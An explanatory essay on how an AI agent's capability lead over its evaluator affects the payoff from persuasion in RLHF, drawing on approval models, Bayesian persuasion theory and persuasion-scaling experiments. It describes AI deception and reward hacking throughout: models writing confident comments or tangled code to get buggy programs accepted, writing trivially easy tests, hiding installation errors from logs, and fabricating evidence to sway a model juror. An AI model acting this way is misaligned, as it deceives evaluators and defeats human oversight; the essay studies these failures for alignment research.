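# How the capability gap between an AI agent and its evaluator changes the payoff from persuasion

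## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of AI systems can rarely write down in full what makes an output good, so they train on judgements instead. A person or another model evaluates the system's outputs, and training makes those judged good more likely. A system can get a good judgement by doing good work or by making its work look better than it is. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have long worried that the second approach becomes more common as a system becomes more capable than its judges.

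Suppose a language model writes a program with a bug that appears only on unusual inputs, and a reviewer has ten minutes to accept or reject it. The model could find and fix the bug, or it could leave the bug in place and write code and comments that look correct, such as a confident note that the faulty loop covers every case. A reviewer who cannot find the bug in ten minutes accepts either version. Acceptance is worth the same to the model either way, and the note may well be easier to write than the fix.

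*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment. The reviewers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could write test cases and run the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model was never told to mislead anyone, but after training on a reward that imitated this style of checking, its wrong programs tended to be harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote.

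### Approval as a reward

The agent is the AI system that produces an output. The evaluator, or judge, is the person or model that decides whether the output is good. Approval is the score or acceptance that the evaluator gives the output, which serves as the agent's reward.

The most familiar training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect human ratings of a model's outputs, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They use a reward model because training needs a very large number of scores, and asking a person for each one would cost too much.

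RLHF therefore involves three measures of an output, which Wen and colleagues keep separate. The first is whether the output is correct, as careful experts without a time limit would establish. The second is the rating an ordinary evaluator gives under time pressure. The third is the reward model's score, which is the only one that drives the training. The reward model learns from hurried human ratings, so it tends to inherit their weaknesses. If people give extra credit to answers that sound assertive or run long, the reward model will too. It can also have faults of its own. An earlier summarising system, trained on an automatic score, learned to produce summaries that scored well but were barely readable. Any human reader would have rejected them, which limits the harm. A bad output that both the reward model and the human reader rate highly is more serious, because neither check catches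 it.

All of this can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Training reinforces whatever scored well. If confident comments on faulty code scored well, the model will write more of them, whether or not anything inside it represents the comments as false.

### An agent with no long-term plan

Even a very short-sighted agent has a reason to mislead its evaluator. A myopic approval-maximizing agent seeks only the approval it receives within the current episode, which runs from the task to the verdict. It does not plan beyond the episode, so it has no interest in being trusted later.

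In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worked out which incentives remain in an agent of this type. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. The Google DeepMind team proposed training on the immediate reward alone, with a horizon of a single action, which is stricter than a horizon of a whole episode. An overseer supplies the foresight by estimating how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and that estimate becomes part of the immediate reward. The design is meant to stop what they call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs to combine several steps to get a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want.

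Their coding experiment shows the difference. An agent first wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote a program, which the experimenters graded using those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass. Easy tests benefited the agent only by raising the grade its program later received. Myopic training removes that incentive, and the agent trained this way scored better on independent, high-quality tests.

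The misleading comment, by contrast, is part of the submission that the reviewer judges, so the agent benefits from it immediately. Farquhar and colleagues class such cases as single-step reward hacking and say that their method cannot solve them. Their example is sycophancy, where a chatbot picks the reply that matches the user's beliefs over the true one. In their formal analysis, an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. By this definition, a myopic agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval for its present action, for example by making a human rater expect good results from it. They also warn that an overseer who lets the agent explain why its action is a good idea may make single-step hacking more likely.

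The theorem shows that the agent would benefit from higher approval, but not how much approval it can gain through persuasion or whether training will lead it to persuade. A judge who knows about the incentive may also become wary and discount the agent's claims, which can reduce or eliminate the gain. The myopic agent is still a useful case because any gain it makes from persuasion comes from a single verdict, without help from tampering, reputation or long deception.

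### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means anything in an output that changes the evaluator's verdict without changing the quality of the work. This includes much that nobody would object to, such as a comment that correctly explains a strange-looking line, which may save a sound program from rejection without improving it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading the evaluator or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. The confident note above the faulty loop is manipulation. Code can also be manipulative if it is so tangled that the reviewer stops reading it and relies on a few easy tests, even though it makes no false statement.

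The line between persuasion and better work depends on how quality is measured. Wen and colleagues observed that their reviewers often looked first for a few common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and that the trained model made fewer of them. If quality comes in degrees, removing such a slip improves the program. But their experiment counts a program as correct only if it passes every test in the benchmark. By that standard, a program with a second, hidden bug is just as wrong after the visible slip is removed, and the failure is harder to catch. The same edit is therefore better work on the first measure and persuasion on the second. A right-or-wrong measure makes the results countable, but it classifies some real, partial improvements as persuasion.

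### What Christiano asked of the overseer

The idea of an approval-directed agent comes largely from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Abstract approval-direction*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes his proposal as an agent that picks the action its human overseer would, on reflection, rate most highly. Christiano contrasted this with the usual design, in which engineers specify a goal and the agent pursues it by whatever means work. An approval-directed agent acts only in ways that look good to the overseer, so a clever plan that the overseer cannot follow gets no approval. This makes the agent less powerful, but it also makes mistakes in specifying its purpose less dangerous.

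Christiano wanted to start with a human overseer and a modestly capable agent and strengthen both together, so that the overseer always stayed more capable than the agent. He also saw that greater general intelligence would not be enough, because the overseer would have to know everything the agent knew. The problem of ensuring this is called informed oversight.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows why an overseer can fail even when it is smarter than the agent. In one example, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has several possible solutions and hands in only part of its grid. The overseer is the better solver and can produce complete grids of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's fragment. Because the overseer has not thought of the agent's solution, it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any valid one. In a second example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that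 contain no hidden messages but cannot detect such messages. It must then give every picture the same score, so it rewards either both clean pictures and those with messages, or neither.

A comment on the page points out that the Sudoku agent can justify itself by revealing the whole grid, and a reward can encourage it to do so, but there is no short proof that a cat picture is clean. It may only be possible to prove that one is not. The reviewer's bug resembles the cat pictures because a few passing tests prove very little about a program, and the model has no reason to volunteer the failing input that would prove it wrong. One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking along with its output. The overseer must then understand something of how the agent thinks, which Arbital treats as a serious requirement in its own right.

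An overseer who is more capable than the agent faces these difficulties. In current training, the evaluator is often less capable than the agent, at least on some tasks. The question here is how the value of persuasion changes as that gap widens.

### Skill, knowledge, information and time

The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds the evaluator on the task being judged. The agent can be ahead in any of four things and behind in others. In the Sudoku example, the agent has more information than the evaluator but less skill.

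A gap in skill means the agent can do or assess something the evaluator could not, even with the same facts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players until after the game. A gap in knowledge means the agent has learned relevant facts or methods that the evaluator has not, such as how a particular software library behaves. A gap in access to information means the agent can see something the evaluator cannot, such as a long document or the log of a failed run. A gap in time means the evaluator could reach the right verdict but must decide before it has had enough time to do so.

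Experimenters create these gaps in different ways. Some compare larger and smaller models, which changes the agent's skill and knowledge together. Others show the agent a text that the judge can't see. Wen and colleagues relied mainly on time. In their second task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the people who had determined the correct answers had no time limit. Wen and colleagues recruited competent evaluators and note that they did not vary the evaluators' ability. Their study can therefore show what training does at one fixed setting of the gap, but not whether the effect grows as the gap widens.

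A result about one kind of gap may not apply to another. A reviewer who misses a bug in ten minutes might find it in an hour. The extra time would help little if the reviewer does not know the programming language, and not at all if finding the bug requires a log that only the agent can read.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that persuasion becomes more important as AI systems improve can mean three things. It can mean that a stronger agent changes more minds when arguing for the same position. It can mean that adding persuasion, without changing the quality of the work, increases a stronger agent's approval more than a weaker agent's. Or it can mean that a larger share of a stronger agent's approval comes from wrong answers.

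The first and second can each hold without the other. A stronger agent may argue better yet gain little by it, because reviewers already accept nearly everything it submits or have learned to ignore its comments. If the agent argues no better than before but the reviewer has two minutes instead of ten, a comment that used to make no difference may begin to decide the verdict. Persuasion can also gain an agent more approval while the share of that approval from wrong answers falls, if it mostly wins acceptance for correct programs that a puzzled reviewer would have rejected.

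An invented example shows how much the third claim can differ from the others. A weaker agent submits 100 programs, of which 50 are right. The reviewer accepts all the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so 20 of the 70 accepted programs are wrong, or 29%. A stronger agent also submits 100 programs and gets 90 right. It is better at passing off its failures, so the reviewer accepts 6 of its 10 wrong programs, or 60%, compared with 40% for the weaker agent. Yet only 6 of its 96 accepted programs are wrong, about 6%, because it writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

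Suppose the developers now give the stronger agent harder problems, as developers tend to do, and it gets only 40 of 100 right. If the reviewer still accepts 40% of wrong programs, then 24 of the 64 accepted programs are wrong, or 38%. The share from wrong answers is now higher than the weaker agent's, but persuasion did not cause the increase.

The claims also need different evidence. Experimenters can test the first just by counting changed minds, which may be why it has attracted so many experiments. To test the second, they have to show judges the same work with and without the persuasion, at more than one size of gap. To test the third, they need a reliable answer key for everything the judges accepted, which is hardest to get on tasks where the agent is furthest ahead.

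## Theory: when persuasion pays more and when it does not

Three numbers are enough to reproduce the example of the 100 programs and to see what drives it. The model below is an invented illustration with round numbers and comes from no published work. Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right. Let r be the rate at which the judge rejects right answers, and let f be the false-acceptance rate, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong ones. The agent's approval A is the chance that the judge accepts its answer:

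A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

The term p(1 − r) is the share of answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and (1 − p)f is the share that are wrong but accepted. Wrong answers therefore make up (1 − p)f / A of all approvals. The table shows three cases, and in each the judge rejects one right answer in ten (r = 0.1).

| Case | Accuracy p | False-acceptance rate f | Approval A | Share from wrong answers |
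|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Stronger agent, same tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Stronger agent, harder tasks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 40% |

As with the 100 programs, the share falls if the agent improves on a fixed set of tasks and rises if the tasks get harder as fast as the agent improves. Here, the weaker agent is as accurate as the stronger agent on harder tasks, so the rise from 25% to 40% comes entirely from the higher false-acceptance rate rather than from extra mistakes, as before.

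The number of wrong answers accepted for each right answer accepted is

(1 − p)/p × f/(1 − r)

The term (1 − p)/p depends only on the agent's accuracy, and f/(1 − r) depends only on the judge's verdicts. If f doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while accuracy rises from one half to two thirds, the share stays at 25%. If accuracy rises by less than that, the share increases. At 90% accuracy, the share cannot exceed 11%, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

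The payoff from persuasion is the difference in approval for the same work with and without persuasion. Suppose persuasion raises f, the share of wrong answers approved, from 0.3 to 0.6. This adds 15 percentage points of approval for an agent that is right half the time, but only 3 points for one that is right 90% of the time. If honest explanation instead lowers r, the share of right answers rejected, from 0.1 to zero, the less accurate agent gains 5 points and the more accurate one gains 9. With these numbers, the more accurate agent gains more from explaining its right answers than from disguising its wrong ones.

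A rise in f does not prove persuasion either. Suppose 35 of the weaker agent's 50 wrong answers are obvious mistakes, which the judge catches, and 15 are subtle ones, which the judge misses. The agent then learns to avoid 30 of the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else. It now gives 20 wrong answers, and the judge still accepts the 15 subtle ones. The false-acceptance rate rises from 30% to 75%, even though the judge is deceived no more often than before. Experimenters who report only that rate could easily mistake the rise for manipulation.

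### What honest improvement earns

If r and f stay fixed while accuracy improves a little, approval changes at the rate

dA/dp = (1 − r) − f

This is the judge's discernment, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. When f is 0.3, discernment is 0.6, so an agent that turns ten wrong answers into right ones gains six acceptances on average. When f doubles to 0.6, discernment halves to 0.3 and the same improvement gains only three. When f reaches 1 − r (0.9 here), honest work gains nothing, because the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Beyond that point, honest work lowers the agent's approval. This could happen on a question where most people, including the judge, hold the same mistaken belief.

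Low discernment can also affect whether an agent chooses to work or persuade. Suppose the agent has enough effort to raise either its accuracy or its false-acceptance rate by 30 points, or each by 15. The weaker agent in the table would reach an approval of 0.78 by working, 0.75 by persuading and 0.74 by splitting its effort. Splitting comes last because correcting wrong answers leaves fewer to disguise, and adds less approval when the judge already accepts more of them.

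On harder problems, where the agent starts out right only 30% of the time, persuading has a higher payoff than working, 0.69 compared with 0.66. If the same effort adds the same number of points either way, honest work has the higher payoff when the agent's starting accuracy is above r + f, which is 0.4 here. In practice, the gains are unlikely to be equal. If persuasion takes less effort per point, as writing a confident comment probably does, it will also have the higher payoff at some starting accuracies above 0.4.

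*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a version of this choice in the workplace, where a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to teach the tested skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both may be right, because a bonus affects how teachers divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

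Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worthless to her. In their model, any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all his time into speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee, even though the owner values speed and can measure it. They also mention workers who manipulate the measure itself, such as a manager who adjusts the accounts. If the manipulation wastes resources, the employer has to weigh that loss against the real work the incentive produces.

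In feedback training, approval is the measured task, and correctness that the judge can't check is the unmeasured one. The diagnosis applies well here, but a flat fee is not a remedy. It works for the builder because he is willing to work for a certain amount of time without a bonus and will spend that time as the owner wishes. An agent that seeks only approval has no reason to work without a bonus, and a constant reward gives training nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore have to either improve the measure or rely on it less.

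Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory directly to AI. In their model, an output has many dimensions of quality and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that an agent influenced by the evaluation puts too little effort into the rest. This result holds at every level of capability, so it does not show that the problem grows with capability.

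Wang and Huang base their claim about growth on an argument about tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and each pair that interacts is one more thing to evaluate. They expect evaluation budgets to grow more slowly than this, so that the evaluated fraction shrinks towards zero. One objection is that a single check of the final result can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single score carries too little information. Their answer seems too quick, because a fault in any part of a program can make its final test fail, even though the result is only a pass or a fail.

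Wang and Huang also conjecture that the agent puts all its effort into real work until its capability passes a threshold, after which it spends some effort on making its outputs harder to assess. Above the threshold, greater capability may leave the developer worse off over some range of capability. They reason that each further improvement in the work brings a smaller gain than the one before, while the benefit of weakening the evaluation keeps growing. They acknowledge that their proof is incomplete, and they have to assume that evaluation never gets more thorough as the agent improves.

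The approval model also contains an opposing effect, because an agent that makes few errors has few to disguise. On fixed tasks, as accuracy approaches 100%, the agent has less left to gain from either honest improvement or disguise. Which gain runs out first depends on how much effort each takes, and that can't be determined from either model.

### A judge who expects persuasion

So far the judge has not reacted to the agent's incentives, although a wary one would discount its claims.

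Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether anyone can persuade a perfectly rational judge who understands exactly what the other side is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She therefore acquits everyone if she sees no evidence and convicts the guilty 30% if she sees complete evidence.

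The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge can work out that an implicated defendant is guilty half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

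In the approval model, p is 0.3, r is zero, f is 3/7 and A is 0.6, so half of the approval comes from wrong answers.

The prosecutor can do this because the verdict is all or nothing. He loses nothing when evidence makes the judge surer of innocence, since she would have acquitted anyway. He can therefore give her certainty about 40 innocent defendants and leave her in doubt about the other 60. If she instead reported her probability of guilt and he earned a reward in proportion to it, he would gain nothing on average, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. For the same reason, an agent has less to exploit in a score that reflects the judge's honest confidence than in an accept-or-reject verdict, provided that the judge is this well informed.

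The judge's standard for accepting answers limits what persuasion can achieve. Let t be the lowest chance of being right at which she accepts an answer. In the courtroom, t is one half. She accepts a group of answers that look the same to her only if at least a fraction t of them are right, so at most 1 − t of the answers in any accepted group are wrong. Wrong answers therefore make up at most 1 − t of all the answers she accepts.

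This argument does not depend on the agent's ability. A more capable agent may find a more convincing style for its wrong answers, but if it uses that style too often, the judge stops accepting answers written in it. If the judge accepts only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, no more than 10% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however capable the agent is.

Approval, A, also has a ceiling of p/t, because the share of the agent's answers that are both right and accepted is at least tA and cannot be more than p. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses this framework to model an AI adviser that knows more than the user. The paper derives the ceiling for a bar of one half. To show what the ceiling allows, the next table compares an agent that lets the judge tell every right answer from every wrong one with an agent that persuades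 as effectively as possible.

| Accuracy p | Approval with full disclosure | Highest approval with persuasion | Gain | Share from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |

The agent's gain from persuasion rises with its accuracy until accuracy reaches the judge's bar for approval, and then it falls. A weak agent has few right answers, so it can get only a few wrong ones approved along with them. An agent above the bar can get all its answers approved by keeping the judge from telling right from wrong, but it gains less as its accuracy rises because fewer of its answers are wrong.

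Even with this limit, the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than they would be without the prosecutor. She convicts 60 people, half of them rightly, and acquits 40, all of them rightly. That makes 70 correct verdicts out of 100, the same number she would get by acquitting everyone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that this holds for any number of independent claims if the adviser wants the user to accept as many as possible. The adviser's extra knowledge then makes the user no more accurate than the base rates alone. When the claims are related, advice on one also reveals something about the others, so the user can do better than the base rates. Yachbes and Tardos show that she can get at most 1.5 times as many claims right as she would from base rates, and in their worked example the improvement is about 26%.

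A stricter judge leaves less room for persuasion. With a bar of 75%, the prosecutor can win at most 40 convictions, 10 of them wrong. Robertson finds something similar for a judge who is strongly averse to losses, but notes that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how averse she is. If a prosecutor designs his evidence for a bar of 50% and the judge's bar is actually 55%, he wins no convictions. An AI system in training can probably find the bar by trial and error, since it receives a very large number of verdicts.

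Verdicts alone do not show how much persuasion took place. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors persuaded as effectively as possible, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and none of the acquitted ones were, so only 20% of all defendants were guilty. If earlier prosecutors disclosed everything, 40% of all defendants were guilty. A developer who sees only that raters approve 40% of a model's answers faces the same uncertainty.

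### When the limit fails

In a review, Kamenica (2019) restricts this literature to decision-makers who understand how their information is produced and respond to it rationally. The judge must know the agent's policy, meaning how it behaves when it is right and when it is wrong, and how often its answers are right to begin with, but evaluators in feedback training often know neither.

Suppose a judge wants to accept only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right. With the weaker agent in the first table, 75% of the answers she accepted were right, so she keeps accepting answers that look like those. The developers then replace that agent with the stronger one on harder tasks, and only 60% of the answers she accepts are right, well below her minimum. If she had known about the change, she would have rejected these answers until she found a better way to tell right answers from wrong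 ones.

RLHF makes this failure likely, because training changes the model's behaviour after people have rated it. Unless the developers collect new ratings and show raters the correct answers, no evaluator learns that confident comments no longer indicate a correct answer.

A mistaken base rate does similar damage even if the agent becomes no more persuasive. If f stays at 0.3 but harder tasks lower accuracy from 50% to 30%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 44%. A judge who still expects half of the answers to be right will not notice this increase. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) extends the theory to cases where the two sides start with different beliefs, which is closer to the situation of a rater who does not know how hard the developers have made the tasks.

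Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal what his investigation finds. A language model that comments on its own code faces no such restriction. But dishonesty alone does not remove the limit. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who follows an announced reporting policy only some of the time and otherwise sends whatever message suits him. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

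To apply the same idea to the prosecutor, suppose that in some fraction of cases he ignores his investigation and reports guilt. If this fraction is below three in seven, he can still win 60 convictions by making his real investigations clear more of the innocent. Above three in seven, a report of guilt is right less than half the time whatever he does, so the judge acquits everyone. She can cope with his lying if she knows how often he does it, so the danger is that she underestimates how often.

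Language models that play the judge seem to badly underestimate the payoff from persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026) trained small language models as prosecutors in cases drawn from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor was supposed to argue from a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was mainly the rise in the juror's probability. When the juror started at 10%, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after.

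A rational juror who knew the prosecutor's policy and started from an accurate 10% estimate of the probability of guilt would show no rise on average. But the experimenters chose the 10% rather than measuring a rate of guilt, so some of the rise may be a reasonable response to real evidence. It is harder to excuse the fabrications, claims with no basis in the evidence list, which increased from about one per game to more than six.

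After training, the prosecutor used false information in 73% of games against a juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 50%, and in nearly all games against a juror who put it at 10%. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, requiring stronger evidence to convict protects the judge because she also knows how much the evidence is worth. The second juror was more reluctant to convict but apparently could not tell which claims to discount, so its reluctance only increased the prosecutor's reward for inventing stronger ones.

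### Evidence the judge cannot see

A judge may also be capable of assessing the work but not see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards in this situation. The human evaluator compares pairs of attempts at a task and tends to prefer the better one, but she sees only part of what the agent did, such as a log file, and has to form a belief about the rest.

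Each attempt then has a true value, which depends on what happened, and an apparent value, which is what the human expects it to be worth given what she saw. Standard RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so with enough data it trains the agent to maximise apparent value.

Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the average amount by which attempts look better than they are, and underestimation error as the average amount by which they look worse. They then define two failures, both relative to an agent that is truly the best. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it increases the human's overestimation error and looks better overall as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces the human's underestimation error but does less valuable work. For example, a student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving to a supervisor that last week's work got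 done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

Their main theorem compares the truly best agent with the agent that looks best. If the truly best agent does not look best and the best-looking agent is not truly best, the best-looking agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best agent to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. It is called deceptive inflation when overestimation and apparent value both rise, and overjustification when underestimation and true value both fall.

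The approval model is the special case in which a right answer is worth one, a wrong answer is worth zero, and the judge either accepts or rejects. Overestimation is then (1 − p)f, underestimation is pr, and approval exceeds accuracy by the first minus the second. For the stronger agent on harder tasks, that difference is 0.30 − 0.05, or 25 percentage points.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for running computations on graphics cards. The human sees only the log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally or install it with a command that discards error messages. If a normal installation fails, the log shows the error. If the agent discards the error, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the human can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it.

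If the human thinks it unlikely that the agent hid a failure, she rates the silent log above the one with the error, and training teaches the agent to discard its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious the human would have to be before hiding errors stopped improving the agent's ratings. When they trained agents on simulated ratings, the agents switched strategies at exactly the calculated threshold.

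Making the human more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In one setting, the simulated human was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. The agent stopped hiding errors, but it installed CUDA openly when skipping it would have been better, because skipping would have looked like a cover-up. In a companion example, a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. The agent skips the installation if the human trusts that silence, and fills the log with detail she does not want to read if she distrusts it.

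One remedy is to give the learning system a description of what the human could see and what she would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed. It produced the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those results to luck. The method requires an accurate description of the human's beliefs, which nobody has for a real rater.

Lang and colleagues also note that if the human knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average and the problem would disappear. They call this case unrealistic. Such a human is essentially Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, but gives a graded score instead of a verdict. The two theories reach different conclusions mainly because they make opposite assumptions about what the judge knows.

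The theorem does not imply that the damage grows with the agent's capability. A more capable agent has more options, such as using a command that discards errors. These extra options can raise the highest apparent value the agent can reach, but never lower it. The true value of the policy that reaches it may go up or down, because the new options can include better ways to do the work as well as better ways to hide errors.

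### What experiments can test

Under the approval model, a stronger agent on a fixed set of tasks can have a higher false-acceptance rate even as wrong answers make up a smaller share of its approvals. If experimenters choose harder tasks to hold accuracy constant, that share should rise with the false-acceptance rate. To test this, they would have to report accuracy, mistaken rejections and false acceptances for both sets of tasks. A falling share on the fixed set would not be a reason to expect the same on the harder set, which is closer to how people use new models.

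Training should also go worse when the judge starts out barely able to tell right answers from wrong ones, with approval rising but accuracy improving little or not at all. If accuracy improved just as much as under a more discerning judge, the theoretical model would be missing something important, perhaps that good work and convincing work come from the same skills. Researchers have measured false-acceptance rates before and after feedback training, which provides direct evidence on this prediction.

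A judge's knowledge of the agent should matter as much as the judge's intelligence. Experimenters could test this by telling one group of judges how often the agent is right on these tasks and showing them its past answers alongside the correct ones, while a second group judges without this information. Among the answers the informed group accepts, the share that are wrong should stay near or below the limit set by the group's own acceptance standard, even as the agent gets stronger. If that share kept rising, the judges would be failing to use what they knew, and the limit for rational judges would offer little protection in practice.

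Lang and colleagues' result suggests that showing a judge the full record could distinguish between kinds of capability gap. This should remove most of the agent's advantage if she accepts bad work because she cannot see part of the record, but help much less if she lacks the skill to understand it.

None of these theories determines how quickly the false-acceptance rate rises as the gap widens. The approval model takes f as given, and the limit for a rational judge holds at any gap. Elo-based models of oversight, which rate agents and judges as chess players are rated, assume a curve, but its shape has to come from experiments.

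## Persuasion experiments across model sizes

Two large experiments measured how persuasiveness changes with language model size. Both tracked shifts in political opinion, so they test the first of the three claims, that a stronger agent changes more minds. They provide much weaker evidence on whether a stronger agent gains more approval for the same work, and no evidence on how much of its approval comes from wrong answers.

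### A single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 language models each wrote three arguments of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to read one of these 720 arguments, an argument written by a person, or nothing, and then asked how far they agreed with the position. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between people who read an argument and people who read nothing.

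Twenty-two of the models were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave them all the same additional training in following instructions, so that differences in that training would not be mistaken for effects of size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models whose sizes are not public. The main analysis assumed 300 billion parameters for each, although unconfirmed reports put the figure near 1.7 trillion.

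A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models did better, by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). But a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus, and no model did significantly better than the human writers.

The researchers then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive. Of the features they tested, only task completion predicted persuasiveness. This score gave one point each for writing legible English, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary and the amount of moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no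 longer had a statistically significant effect. Both commercial models already had perfect scores.

The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports that task completion appears to account for the advantage of larger models. The published article calls it only a potential explanation, which is safer because the team had not planned this analysis in advance and task completion may simply accompany something else that improves with size. The score is also crude, since two models that both write legibly, on topic and for the right side get the same 3 points even if one argues far better. Persuasiveness could therefore keep rising after the score reaches its maximum.

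If task completion is the explanation, though, much of the size effect in this experiment reflects basic competence. A larger model that stays on topic has done better work than a smaller one that doesn't. That is more an improvement in quality, which an evaluator should reward, than in persuasion.

### A conversation

Later in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested conversations instead of single messages in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

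Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed text. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

This time the researchers measured scale by compute, the total number of calculations in a model's main training run. Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. For example, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B are nearly the same size, but Llama 3 70B took about five times as much compute because its developers trained it on five times as much text.

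The next table shows the estimated percentage-point gain in persuasive effect for a tenfold increase in scale. The figures in the first row were converted from the natural logarithm.

| Experiment and models | Measure of scale | Gain per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, all models | Parameters | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Conversation, all models | Compute | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
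| Conversation, open models with identical post-training | Compute | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Conversation, models with developers' own post-training | Compute | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Training a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute if the amount of training text stays the same, but a hundred times if the text grows in proportion.

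The estimate for open models is the cleanest because the researchers gave all of them the same post-training (the training that follows the main run and shapes how a model behaves). Among models with their developers' own post-training, the researchers found no reliable trend. The interval for these models includes both a decline and a rise as steep as the one among the open models, so the result is weak evidence that scale no longer matters for them.

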